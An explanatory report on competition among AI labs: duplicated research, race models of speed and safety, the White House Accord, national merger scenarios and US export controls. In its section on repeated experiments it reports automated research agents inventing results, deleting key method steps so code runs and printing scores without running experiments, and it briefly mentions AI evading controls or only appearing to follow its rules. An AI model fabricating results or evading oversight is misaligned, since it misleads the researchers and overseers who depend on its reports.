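
Duplication is common even in academic science, where researchers publish their results. Hagstrom (1974) found that nearly two-thirds of scientists had at least once had a discovery published by someone else first. *MACC* (2026), a paper about organising AI agents for scientific research, attributes duplication to the rewards for being first. Researchers hold back results to protect their claim to a discovery, so other teams test the same hypotheses. AI companies probably have an even stronger reason for secrecy, because a better training method can win them customers.

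The possible saving also depends on how labs split their research compute between experiments and the final training of models for release, both of which are included in Gan's research share. A shared finding can save another lab an experiment, but a lab that wants its own model still has to train it.

Suppose final training takes 30 percent of each lab's research compute, a figure chosen only for illustration. Four equal labs that shared every finding would still spend 22.5 percent of their combined research compute on three training runs that a merged lab could skip. The merged lab would probably use some of that compute to train one larger model. Labs rarely publish the actual share, so there is no reliable figure to use instead of the 30 percent.

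### What happens when AI agents do the research?

Experiments with AI agents provide more detail because people can read what every agent tried. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, built automated labs that could post papers to a shared server and read each other's work. Each lab was a team of AI agents that chose an idea, wrote and ran the code, and reported the result. The labs looked for ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve more of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. The model initially solved 70.2 percent of them.

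| | One lab | Three labs sharing papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Total cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |
| Best score | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Papers written before a score of 76.2% | 23 | 7 |

The three labs spent three times as much money and improved the best score by 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, especially since 120 attempts are more likely to include a lucky one than 40. Schmidgall and Moor acknowledge that the parallel labs sometimes tested overlapping ideas.

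Parallel research looks much less wasteful up to a score of 76.2 percent. The table's figure of seven papers is probably per lab. If so, the three labs had written about 21 papers between them when they reached that score, compared with 23 for the single lab, so they would have lost almost nothing to repetition and got there about three times as fast. The later slowdown may have had more to do with easy improvements running out for everyone than with duplication.

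Schmidgall and Moor would have needed a single lab that wrote 120 papers one after another to separate the two effects, but they don't report one. They did run three more single labs, which averaged 77.4 percent, while the three labs that shared papers averaged 78.7 percent. This suggests that sharing helped a little when each lab did the same amount of work.

In an experiment by Schmidgall and Moor, agents lost more from lacking access to their own lab's earlier work than from lacking access to other labs' work. When a lab could not read its previous papers, its best score levelled off between 73 and 74 percent. The lab that could read them reached 78.2 percent.

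A shared record doesn't always prevent repetition. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared a log of their attempts while rewriting libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language. One agent raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42, and a second agent began working from that version. Both then chose the same next improvement. The first agent submitted it and scored 8.74, and the second submitted its own version two minutes later and got the same score. The second agent had read the log at the start of its session but had not checked it again before submitting.

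This is one incident in a run of 290 attempts, and the paper uses it to argue for its own system, in which an adviser gives each agent a different task. Still, it illustrates a problem that a merger alone would not solve. The agents already belonged to one project and could see each other's results, but nobody had divided up the work. *MACC* also warns that adding many agents without a way to coordinate them can waste a lot of compute.

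### When is repetition useful?

Some parallel research is worth funding because any one approach may fail. Suppose each of four approaches to a problem has an independent 50 percent chance of working. If four labs each try a different one, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 50 percent if they all try the same one.

A merged lab could also fund all four approaches, but its leaders would have to keep paying for three they considered less promising. Separate labs may find it easier to disagree. The benefit comes from the variety of their approaches, so it shrinks if the labs hire similar people, read the same papers and chase the same benchmarks.

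*Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design research, makes a similar distinction. It warns that rediscovering the same innovations reduces the return on research spending. But it also predicts that teams working on the same problem will usually have different strategies and prompts, and it encourages them to combine their results. Teams that seem to be duplicating each other's work may develop methods that work better together.

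Repeating an experiment can also reveal that its result is wrong. The automated labs in Schmidgall and Moor's experiment sometimes invented results. An error-fixing tool would delete the most important part of a method to make the program run, and some programs printed realistic scores without doing the experiment. Schmidgall and Moor accepted a score only after people had checked the code and outputs. A second lab that tried to reproduce the results could have caught the same errors. Such checks may become more valuable as AI systems do more research with less human supervision.

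A check is stronger evidence when it is more independent. In the libexpat project, the second agent filed its duplicate as an independent confirmation. The duplicate did confirm that the change produced a score of 8.74, but it was weaker evidence that the change was the best next step, because both agents used OpenAI's Codex and had started from the same version of the program. A merged lab could get a better check by having two teams work separately with different models, but this would use up some of the compute that the merger had saved.

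## Do more competing labs make frontier development faster?

Splitting one lab into several wastes effort on repeated work, but it also gives each lab rivals to beat. A lab with rivals may move compute from serving customers or safety work into research. The frontier moves faster only if this extra effort outweighs the waste. Models of the race give different results on this because their assumptions about chips, danger and sharing differ.

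### Cutting safety to come first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

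Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

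With μ and e both at 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

Adding teams can raise or lower the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. The effect depends on μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent when μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent when μ is 6 and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

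This model does not include dates, so it can't answer the question about pace. Cutting precautions presumably saves time, but the equations are the same whether the race ends a day early or a year early.

### When does a racing lab slow down?

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a preprint from November 2026, has such a calendar. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the takeoff period. A lab gains by finishing early and by winning a commercial prize that only one lab can win. A catastrophe at any lab, such as a loss of control over its AI, destroys every lab's payoff.

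Delay has a benefit because it gives safety research more time. Gan measures that benefit by V, the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added up over the takeoff period). In the baseline, V is larger when labs are doing more research. The other symbols are:

- N, the number of labs;
- r, the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later;
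- κ, the strength of the contest, where each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ;
- π, the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, the rest being what each lab is worth if it survives without winning.

If one lab speeds up slightly while its rivals don't, its part of the hazard rises by V for each month it saves. Gan assumes that each lab accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the total rises by V/N.

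The lab gains r by receiving its payoff sooner, and it also improves its chance of winning the prize. When the labs are level, that chance is 1/N, and a head start raises it by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) per month. If the prize is Π and a surviving lab is worth B, the lab's expected payoff is Π/N + B. As a fraction of that payoff, the better odds are worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

The lab has no reason to change its speed when the cost equals the two gains:

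V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the condition for a racing lab:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs speed up or slow down together, so no lab gets a head start and all of the added hazard counts. The condition is then just V = r.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. For three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Racing labs therefore refuse any delay that cuts the cumulative hazard by less than 0.083 a month. Under a common rule, they would accept a delay that cuts it by a thirty-third as much.

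Neither competing for the prize nor ignoring part of the hazard produces a fast race alone. If the prize went to a lab at random, the labs would put 0.33 percent of their compute into research and take 55 months. If they competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard its own research adds, they would use 3.1 percent and take about 37 months. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large.

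The contest looks powerful in these results partly because Gan tuned κ to make racing labs put half their compute into research.

### From two labs to five

The calibrated model gives the following results. Gan's main case assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three labs race.

| Arrangement | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
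| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The extreme results are hard to take literally. Under the common rule, the labs do almost no research and wait for their compute to grow. It doubles every six months, so by month 69 each lab has nearly 2,900 times what it started with. With four labs, 95 percent of compute goes to research and 5 percent to safety, which leaves none for customers. This happens because the labs' payoff in the model leaves out revenue. A real lab that stopped serving customers would soon have trouble paying for chips, so 14.6 months is better read as a limit than as a forecast.

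Whether an extra lab speeds up the race also depends on how it changes the total danger. In the main case, a fourth lab adds no danger if everyone's research share stays the same. Each lab is then responsible for a smaller part of the total, which makes it more willing to hurry. Gan also considers labs that each carry a fixed amount of hazard. The right-hand side of the condition is then 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. A third lab still speeds up the race, but a fourth makes each lab slightly slower. The total risk keeps rising because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

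### Where do a new lab's chips come from?

In Gan's model, every new lab starts with as much compute as each existing lab has. This assumption might fit a rich company entering the industry, but not the breakup of an existing lab or an industry where the chip supply limits everyone.

If the industry's total compute were instead fixed at three labs' worth and split equally among the labs, with research shares as in the table, two labs would take about 25 months, four 16.1 and five 17.3. Six labs, also at 95 percent research, would take 18.3 months, slightly longer than three. Once labs have no more compute to move into research, adding competitors only leaves each lab with fewer chips. The calculation is rough because labs with less compute might choose different research shares.

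Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also hold the industry's total resources fixed, and they find that more firms make development faster and more dangerous. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and a larger share of the total goes to speed when there are more firms.

They also identify a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect racing to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm that stays out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

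But a larger total effort doesn't necessarily move the frontier faster, because rival firms may be repeating each other's work. Take a pool of 100 units, with numbers invented for illustration. A single lab puts 40 into speed. Four labs under competitive pressure put in 70 between them, or 17.5 each. If they share nothing and have to take the same steps, each works with less than half the single lab's research effort, and the frontier slows down. If a fraction s of each lab's findings reaches the others, each lab's effective effort is

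70 × (1/4 + s × 3/4)

With these numbers, this exceeds 40, and competition speeds up the frontier, only if s, the share of their rivals' discoveries that the labs learn, is above 0.43. The more rivalry raises research spending, the less sharing is needed. Luck would also help the four labs, since only one of them has to succeed.

Neither Gan nor Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this kind of repetition, so their results describe only how competition affects effort. The loss from duplication must be subtracted afterwards, and as the four-lab calculation showed, its size is mostly unknown.

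### How firm are Gan's numbers?

The 18-month takeoff period, the number of labs and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example, not estimates from data about real labs. For a lower-risk case, Gan uses 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 as the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

| | 75% chance of catastrophe | 25% chance of catastrophe |
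|---|---|---|
| V at which racing labs settle | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share if the prize ignored speed | 0.33% | 5.2% |

Racing labs take 18 months in both columns because Gan refits the model to that figure. The common rule still slows them a great deal in the lower case, though by about 20 months less than in the main case. The contest also accounts for less of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. Its share depends on whether the calculation removes the contest or the shared hazard first. Averaged over the two orders, the share is 65 percent in the main case and 44 percent in the lower one.

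The fit fails if the chance is below about 11.8 percent. Delay then adds so little safety that impatience alone raises the labs' research share above 50 percent, and no value of κ can bring it back to 50. This is a problem for the model because surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that those surveys ask about AI in general, while the model assumes a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

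The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. In a short takeoff, each month at a given capability level is very dangerous, so a lab avoids more danger by hurrying. According to Gan, the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails for about half of that range.

Gan can still run these cases by leaving κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it. Labs then race harder than the scenario assumed, so a takeoff meant to last 9 months takes 7, and one meant to last 12 takes 9.4. The failures therefore show only that the model can't reproduce the speed Gan imposed on it, not that competition has stopped mattering.

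### Would publishing everything slow the labs down?

Gan's most surprising claim is that labs would slow to the pace of a common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. All labs would then share the same frontier, so none could get a head start and the race would end.

The shared hazard would also stop distorting the labs' choices. Gan assumes that the shared frontier moves according to z, the average of the labs' research shares. When one of three labs raises its share by three points, z rises by one. The arrival date and the industry's hazard both depend on z, so the lab weighs the full increase in danger against the benefit of finishing sooner. Its condition is V = r, the same as under a common rule, and the takeoff period is again 69 months.

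The averaging is the weak point because it leaves out the duplicated work that sharing would save. If the three labs' research added up instead, they would have three times the research compute of a single lab and, with a research elasticity of 0.5, would progress √3, or about 1.7, times as fast. With each lab keeping half its compute in research, the takeoff period would then fall from 18 months to 12.5.

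Adding the labs' research shares instead of averaging them doesn't change the pace the frontier settles at in Gan's equations. The labs would still want the pace where V = r, and they would reach it by cutting their research further, until their shares summed to 0.06 percent instead of averaging it. But the claim that publication slows the frontier then depends more on how the labs respond. With averaging, it holds if they cut their research at all, while with adding they have to cut it by more than two-thirds, from 50 percent to below 17. If they cut it by half, publication would speed up the frontier.

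The figure of 1.7 depends on the assumption that the labs shared nothing before and that their work never overlaps afterwards. If half of each lab's findings were already reaching the other two, full publication would speed them up by only about 22 percent, and cutting research by about a third would cancel that gain.

Real labs might not cut their research that much, because they would still have other ways to compete. A lab with more chips could train a larger model from the same published methods, or serve customers faster and more cheaply. Gan adds that labs would keep some research private and publish the rest late, which would restore some of the competition, and that foreign rivals could read the published results.

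China's open-weight developers publish more than the leading American labs, and in 2026 they still released stronger models every few months. That is some evidence against a strong response, though these developers publish only some of their work and are trying to catch up with rivals that publish less.

### Rivals that can watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other. A speed of 1 means racing and 0 means pausing. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. "Pacing" means advancing exactly along the threshold.

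A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing from a level start, because both would lose more in growth than they gained in safety.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
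- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them, so the same two firms could settle at full speed or at half speed. Both would do better at half speed, but neither can bring that about alone if it expects the other to keep racing. So even in this simple model, the number of labs doesn't determine the pace. Fudenberg and Koh don't extend the analysis to a third firm, and the firms in their model learn nothing from each other's research.

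Secrecy makes the slower outcome harder to reach, because a firm whose internal models stay hidden for some time before release can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, as long as the hazard never reaches the upper limit, pacing survives only if the models stay hidden for a short enough time.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable anyone is. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows anyone's capability and 67 percent if every team knows everyone's. Their teams choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, so each has a reason to hold back as long as the other does. Leading labs are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because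 they release models every few months and can change their plans in between.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and it commits each company to four layers of control:

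- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer also covers models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to set standards, but that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

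The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop, so in Gan's model it leaves the race at 18 months. Because audits don't change the number of labs, their impatience or the reward for arriving first, the condition under which a lab races stays the same.

Audits could still lead labs to spend more on safety, which speeds them up in the model. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent because research has become less dangerous. The takeoff period shortens to about 16 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule applied as well. In the model, labs again take the extra compute from their customers at no cost to themselves, so the real speedup would probably be smaller.

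The model also leaves out the most direct way an audit could slow a lab. If an auditor found that an AI system was evading its controls, the board could halt training until engineers fixed the problem. How often that happens will depend on how independent the auditors and board committees are, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

In the model, a voluntary promise to go slower achieves little if only one lab keeps it. When one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent and finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring.

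Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such promises. They find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment, and that all the firms can end up better off. In Gan's model of N labs, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it. For three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small cut by one lab has no effect on the others. For four labs the threshold is 8, so with the same prize a small cut by one lab would give the other three a reason to speed up, although in Gan's calibration they are already at the 95 percent limit and can't.

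## Would a single national project be faster than separate labs?

A government could merge its labs into one project to stop them from racing each other and duplicating work. The merged lab would have more chips than any of the separate labs had. But it might not be faster, because it would also have no domestic rivals, more layers of management and probably stricter security. By late 2026 neither the United States nor China had tried such a merger.

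### Proposals and scenarios

AI 2027 contains the most detailed story of a merger. In mid-2026 China has 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader then starts to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year they also share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres. Within about a year the best researchers all work for a collective led by DeepCent.

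This collective uses almost half of China's AI compute. The rest runs services such as social media recommendations or sits in small, scattered clusters. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The zone has enough electricity for the world's largest single cluster, but it needs at least another year to get enough chips to use that electricity.

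In the story, pooling does not let China catch up with the US. In February 2027 DeepCent still has only half of OpenBrain's compute, much of it in mismatched chips that are hard to connect, and China steals the weights of OpenBrain's latest model to keep up.

The American president in AI 2027 decides against nationalising OpenBrain after advisers warn that doing so would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The United States combines its leading projects in one of the scenario's two endings, but only after OpenBrain has chosen to slow down. AI 2027 presents that merger as a way to give OpenBrain more resources while outside researchers help make its AI safe.

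Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would launch a formal project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style programme the same year. It recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies but did not ask Congress to merge the labs, so the funding could support several competing projects.

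Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because one organisation would hold so much power. Forethought is less sure about the effect on speed. Combining compute would help the United States, but bureaucracy, less innovation or Chinese retaliation, such as a blockade of Taiwan, could cancel the gain.

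### What changes when labs merge

The table shows the direction of each effect if everything else stays the same. It leaves out the direct effect of a Chinese merger on the frontier's pace, which is zero in Gan's country model.

| Effect of merging | Frontier pace if the US merges its labs | US lead if the US merges its labs | US lead if China merges its labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute in one project | Faster | Longer | Shorter |
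| Less repeated work | Faster | Longer | Shorter |
| Tighter security | Little direct change | Longer | Little direct change |
| No domestic rivals | Slower | Shorter | Longer |
| Slower decisions | Slower | Shorter | Longer |
| Lost staff | Slower | Shorter | Longer |
| Fewer different approaches | Probably slower | Probably shorter | Probably longer |

The first two gains may be small in the United States. AI 2027 put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the top American companies were roughly zero to two months apart. If they are that close because findings spread within two months, merging four equal labs would make research only about 9 percent faster at Gan's research elasticity of 0.5. An 8 percent loss of productivity from merging would cancel that gain. But if the labs are close because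 they are making the same discoveries separately, the gain from merging could be much larger.

Losing the rivalry between labs could have a far larger effect. In Gan's contest, a single lab with as much compute as one of the racing labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule, and take 69 months instead of 18. This result assumes the lab has no competitor anywhere, but a national project set up to beat China would still have a rival, and officials could order it to hurry.

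A government could also pay for research without needing revenue from customers. If a national project shifted compute from customers to research, raising research's share from 50 to 90 percent, its research would run about a third faster. The public would have less access to AI services as a result. Forethought expects a single project to offer less access anyway, because it would have no competitors trying to sell better products sooner.

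Speeding up the leader does not always lengthen its lead by much. In the constant-speed example, China is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from American work. If a merger made the American frontier advance 40 percent faster, the lag would eventually grow to only 6.4 months, because China would have more to copy. If China got just 20 percent of its progress from American work, the same merger would eventually increase the lag to about 13 months.

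In the first case, security would affect the lead more than speed would. Cutting the rate of copying by a quarter would lengthen China's lag from six months to eight, even if American research went no faster. In the same example, a Chinese merger that doubled the speed of China's own research would shorten the lag from six months to four and a half.

It is unclear whether one project would be easier to protect. Forethought notes that the government would have fewer security systems to defend and could spend more on each. But China would have a stronger reason to attack, perhaps before the defences were ready, and a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy.

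Strict security also drives people away. The AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if the government moved them to a military base and banned their phones. In AI 2027, when the Pentagon demands security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety. The loss does OpenBrain little harm because AI already does most of the research, but it would hurt a lab much more today. American labs rely on foreign talent, so clearances could weaken one of their main advantages over China. Even with the clearances, one spy in the story still passes algorithmic secrets to Beijing.

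China might also respond to an American merger by merging its own labs. Forethought thinks China might do this faster and more efficiently than the United States, in which case the American merger could speed up the race without extending the US lead.

### Is AI ready for a Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, but it started after physicists had worked out much of the basic science. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that a crash programme works when a problem has a large "surface area", meaning researchers can divide it into known parts and work on them at the same time. They think the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and still not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 the parts, such as enriching uranium and designing explosive lenses, were clearer.

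AI research meets this condition only in part. Labs know that more compute, better training data and more reinforcement learning improve their models, and they can give each job to a separate team. Nobody knows whether these methods are enough to surpass top experts in every field. If the last step needs a single theoretical insight, as Levin and Maas think possible, a huge budget may not produce it much sooner.

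Governments have misjudged this before. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative. Levin and Maas say its goal was what people would now call artificial general intelligence, and that DARPA started with a very primitive understanding of what that would require.

The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium and two bomb designs at the same time, because its leaders did not know which would work. AI labs can run many small experiments in parallel, but a full-scale training run uses so many chips that even a merged lab could do only a few different ones at a time.

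A crash programme might speed up AI capabilities more than safety, because some capabilities research gets quicker feedback. A computer can often check a program or the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, although training a frontier model takes months. Safety research has no equivalent of the Trinity test, which showed at once that the plutonium bomb worked. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether their AI has adopted the rules they trained it to follow or only appears to have.

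Money is probably the largest difference from the 1940s. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP, which Levin and Maas put at about $80 billion a year in 2020. The $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 is about 2 percent of GDP, though not all of it was for frontier AI research.

Levin and Maas define a Manhattan-scale AI effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. The US government could hardly spend ten times as much as the companies running those projects. It also couldn't buy a vast number of extra chips quickly, because demand is already growing faster than supply, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). A national project would have to take most of its chips from companies that already use them or have ordered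 them.

### China still has competing labs

AI 2027's forecast of a merger of Chinese AI companies had not come true by late 2026. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai released rival models that year, and ByteDance, MiniMax, StepFun and Tencent also develop large models. Alibaba took the top Chinese score on Epoch's index from Moonshot in May, and Moonshot regained it in July. There is no public evidence that Beijing has merged these companies or sent most of the country's new chips to one site.

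The AI Futures Project has graded only the scenario's predictions for 2025, so its review does not cover the merger. It found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. If events in China were delayed in proportion, nationalisation would begin around March 2027 instead of mid-2026. This adjustment is generous to the forecast, since a political decision need not depend on progress on AI benchmarks.

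A merger could also have begun without outsiders noticing. In AI 2027, it starts with companies exchanging ideas, which would be easy to hide. The later stages would be harder to hide, because customers and suppliers would notice if one site took more than 80 percent of China's new chips.

China's published plans emphasise using AI across the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption in six key sectors by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Caixin Global's *Year in Review DeepSeek's Breakout Rewrites US China AI Race* (2026). The draft of the next five-year plan, released that October, stressed technological self-reliance. These goals require many companies to use AI rather than one company to reach the frontier first.

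Chinese industrial policy also tends to spread support among companies. The government has named 15 companies to a "national AI team" and made each responsible for a field such as facial recognition or speech recognition. Some cities give companies vouchers that cover part of their spending on rented computing power. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 calls for a national integrated computing network, according to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*. The network could make it easier to pool chips later, but it could just as well serve many separate users.

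China's rules on chips may slow its labs in the short term. Second Thoughts reports that China forbids companies from using imported chips when a domestic alternative is available, even if it is worse. This helps Chinese chipmakers find customers, but a government trying to reach the frontier as soon as possible would give its labs the best chips it could get.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes scarce compute as something Chinese labs now manage. It also describes Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which joins up to 8,192 chips into one computing system. Such systems make large training runs easier, but they are far smaller than the cluster in AI 2027, which has the computing power of two million H100s by February 2027.

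The Chinese state is also funding different routes to general intelligence. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a project in Wuhan that combines large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, and reports plans to extend it across the country. Funding different routes preserves some of the variety that a single project might lose, but it takes money and researchers that could have gone to language models.

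Beijing could still change course. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China's leaders saw the country's economy and technological position. More control would not necessarily mean merging the labs. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a speculative article about how Beijing might react to a very capable Chinese model, includes a scenario in which the government leaves the labs separate and checks new models for dangerous cyber skills before release.

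### Deals between American companies

The United States has not merged its labs either. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) found growing national-security involvement in AI by mid-2026 but no government project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted, though his deadline has not passed. The White House Accord also left the companies as competitors.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the federal programme most often compared to the Manhattan Project, including in the order itself. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. AI companies can take part, but the order does not combine their frontier research or chips.

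American companies have moved compute between labs without government orders. Second Thoughts reported in spring 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI could not make full use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. Under Gan's progress law, a lab that gained 50 percent more compute and used it in the same proportions as before would do research about 22 percent faster. A deal like this gives chips to a lab that can use them better, while both labs can keep their own managers and research plans. But the labs still don't share findings, so they may keep repeating each other's work.

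Company mergers have not reduced the number of frontier labs much. SpaceX, a rocket company, absorbed xAI, and in late 2025 Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that makes AI agents. Neither deal combined two leading developers of frontier models. DGA Group's *AI Decrypted* (2026) says Chinese regulators' scrutiny of the Manus deal showed that it was becoming harder to move AI talent, models and know-how across borders.

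Second Thoughts counted five American companies that could afford to develop frontier models, but described only OpenAI and Anthropic as leading. Meta and xAI have since become more competitive, and by September Artificial Analysis ranked models from both companies above Kimi K3.

Rising costs could still push some of these companies out of the race, but Forethought argues that costs alone won't necessarily leave just one. If the revenue from an advanced AI system is more than twice the cost of training it, two companies could split the market and both profit. American antitrust law would also make it hard for the last few labs to merge without the government's support.

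## What do US export controls restrict, and how well are they enforced?

US export controls on AI cover advanced chips, the memory inside them, the machines that make them and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. For 18 days in June 2026 they also covered two American AI models. Most of the controls require exporters to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. A change in how BIS treats applications can therefore matter as much as a new rule, and its policy on chips for China has changed direction several times since 2025.

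### What each control limits

| Control | Stage of AI development it affects | How soon it could slow Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Research, training and serving customers | Within about a year |
| High-bandwidth memory | Making AI chips in China | Once stockpiles run out |
| Chipmaking machines | Making more and better AI chips in China | Several years |
| Computing rented abroad | Research, training and serving customers | Weeks or months |
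| Access to American models | Distillation, and research that uses the models as tools | The same day |

The timings are rough judgments. A ban on chip sales leaves a country with the chips it already has, but these soon become a small part of what it needs. If a country's compute normally doubles every nine months, then nine months after all new supply stopped, it would have half the compute it would otherwise have had. A ban on American chips alone would have a smaller effect on China, which makes some of its own.

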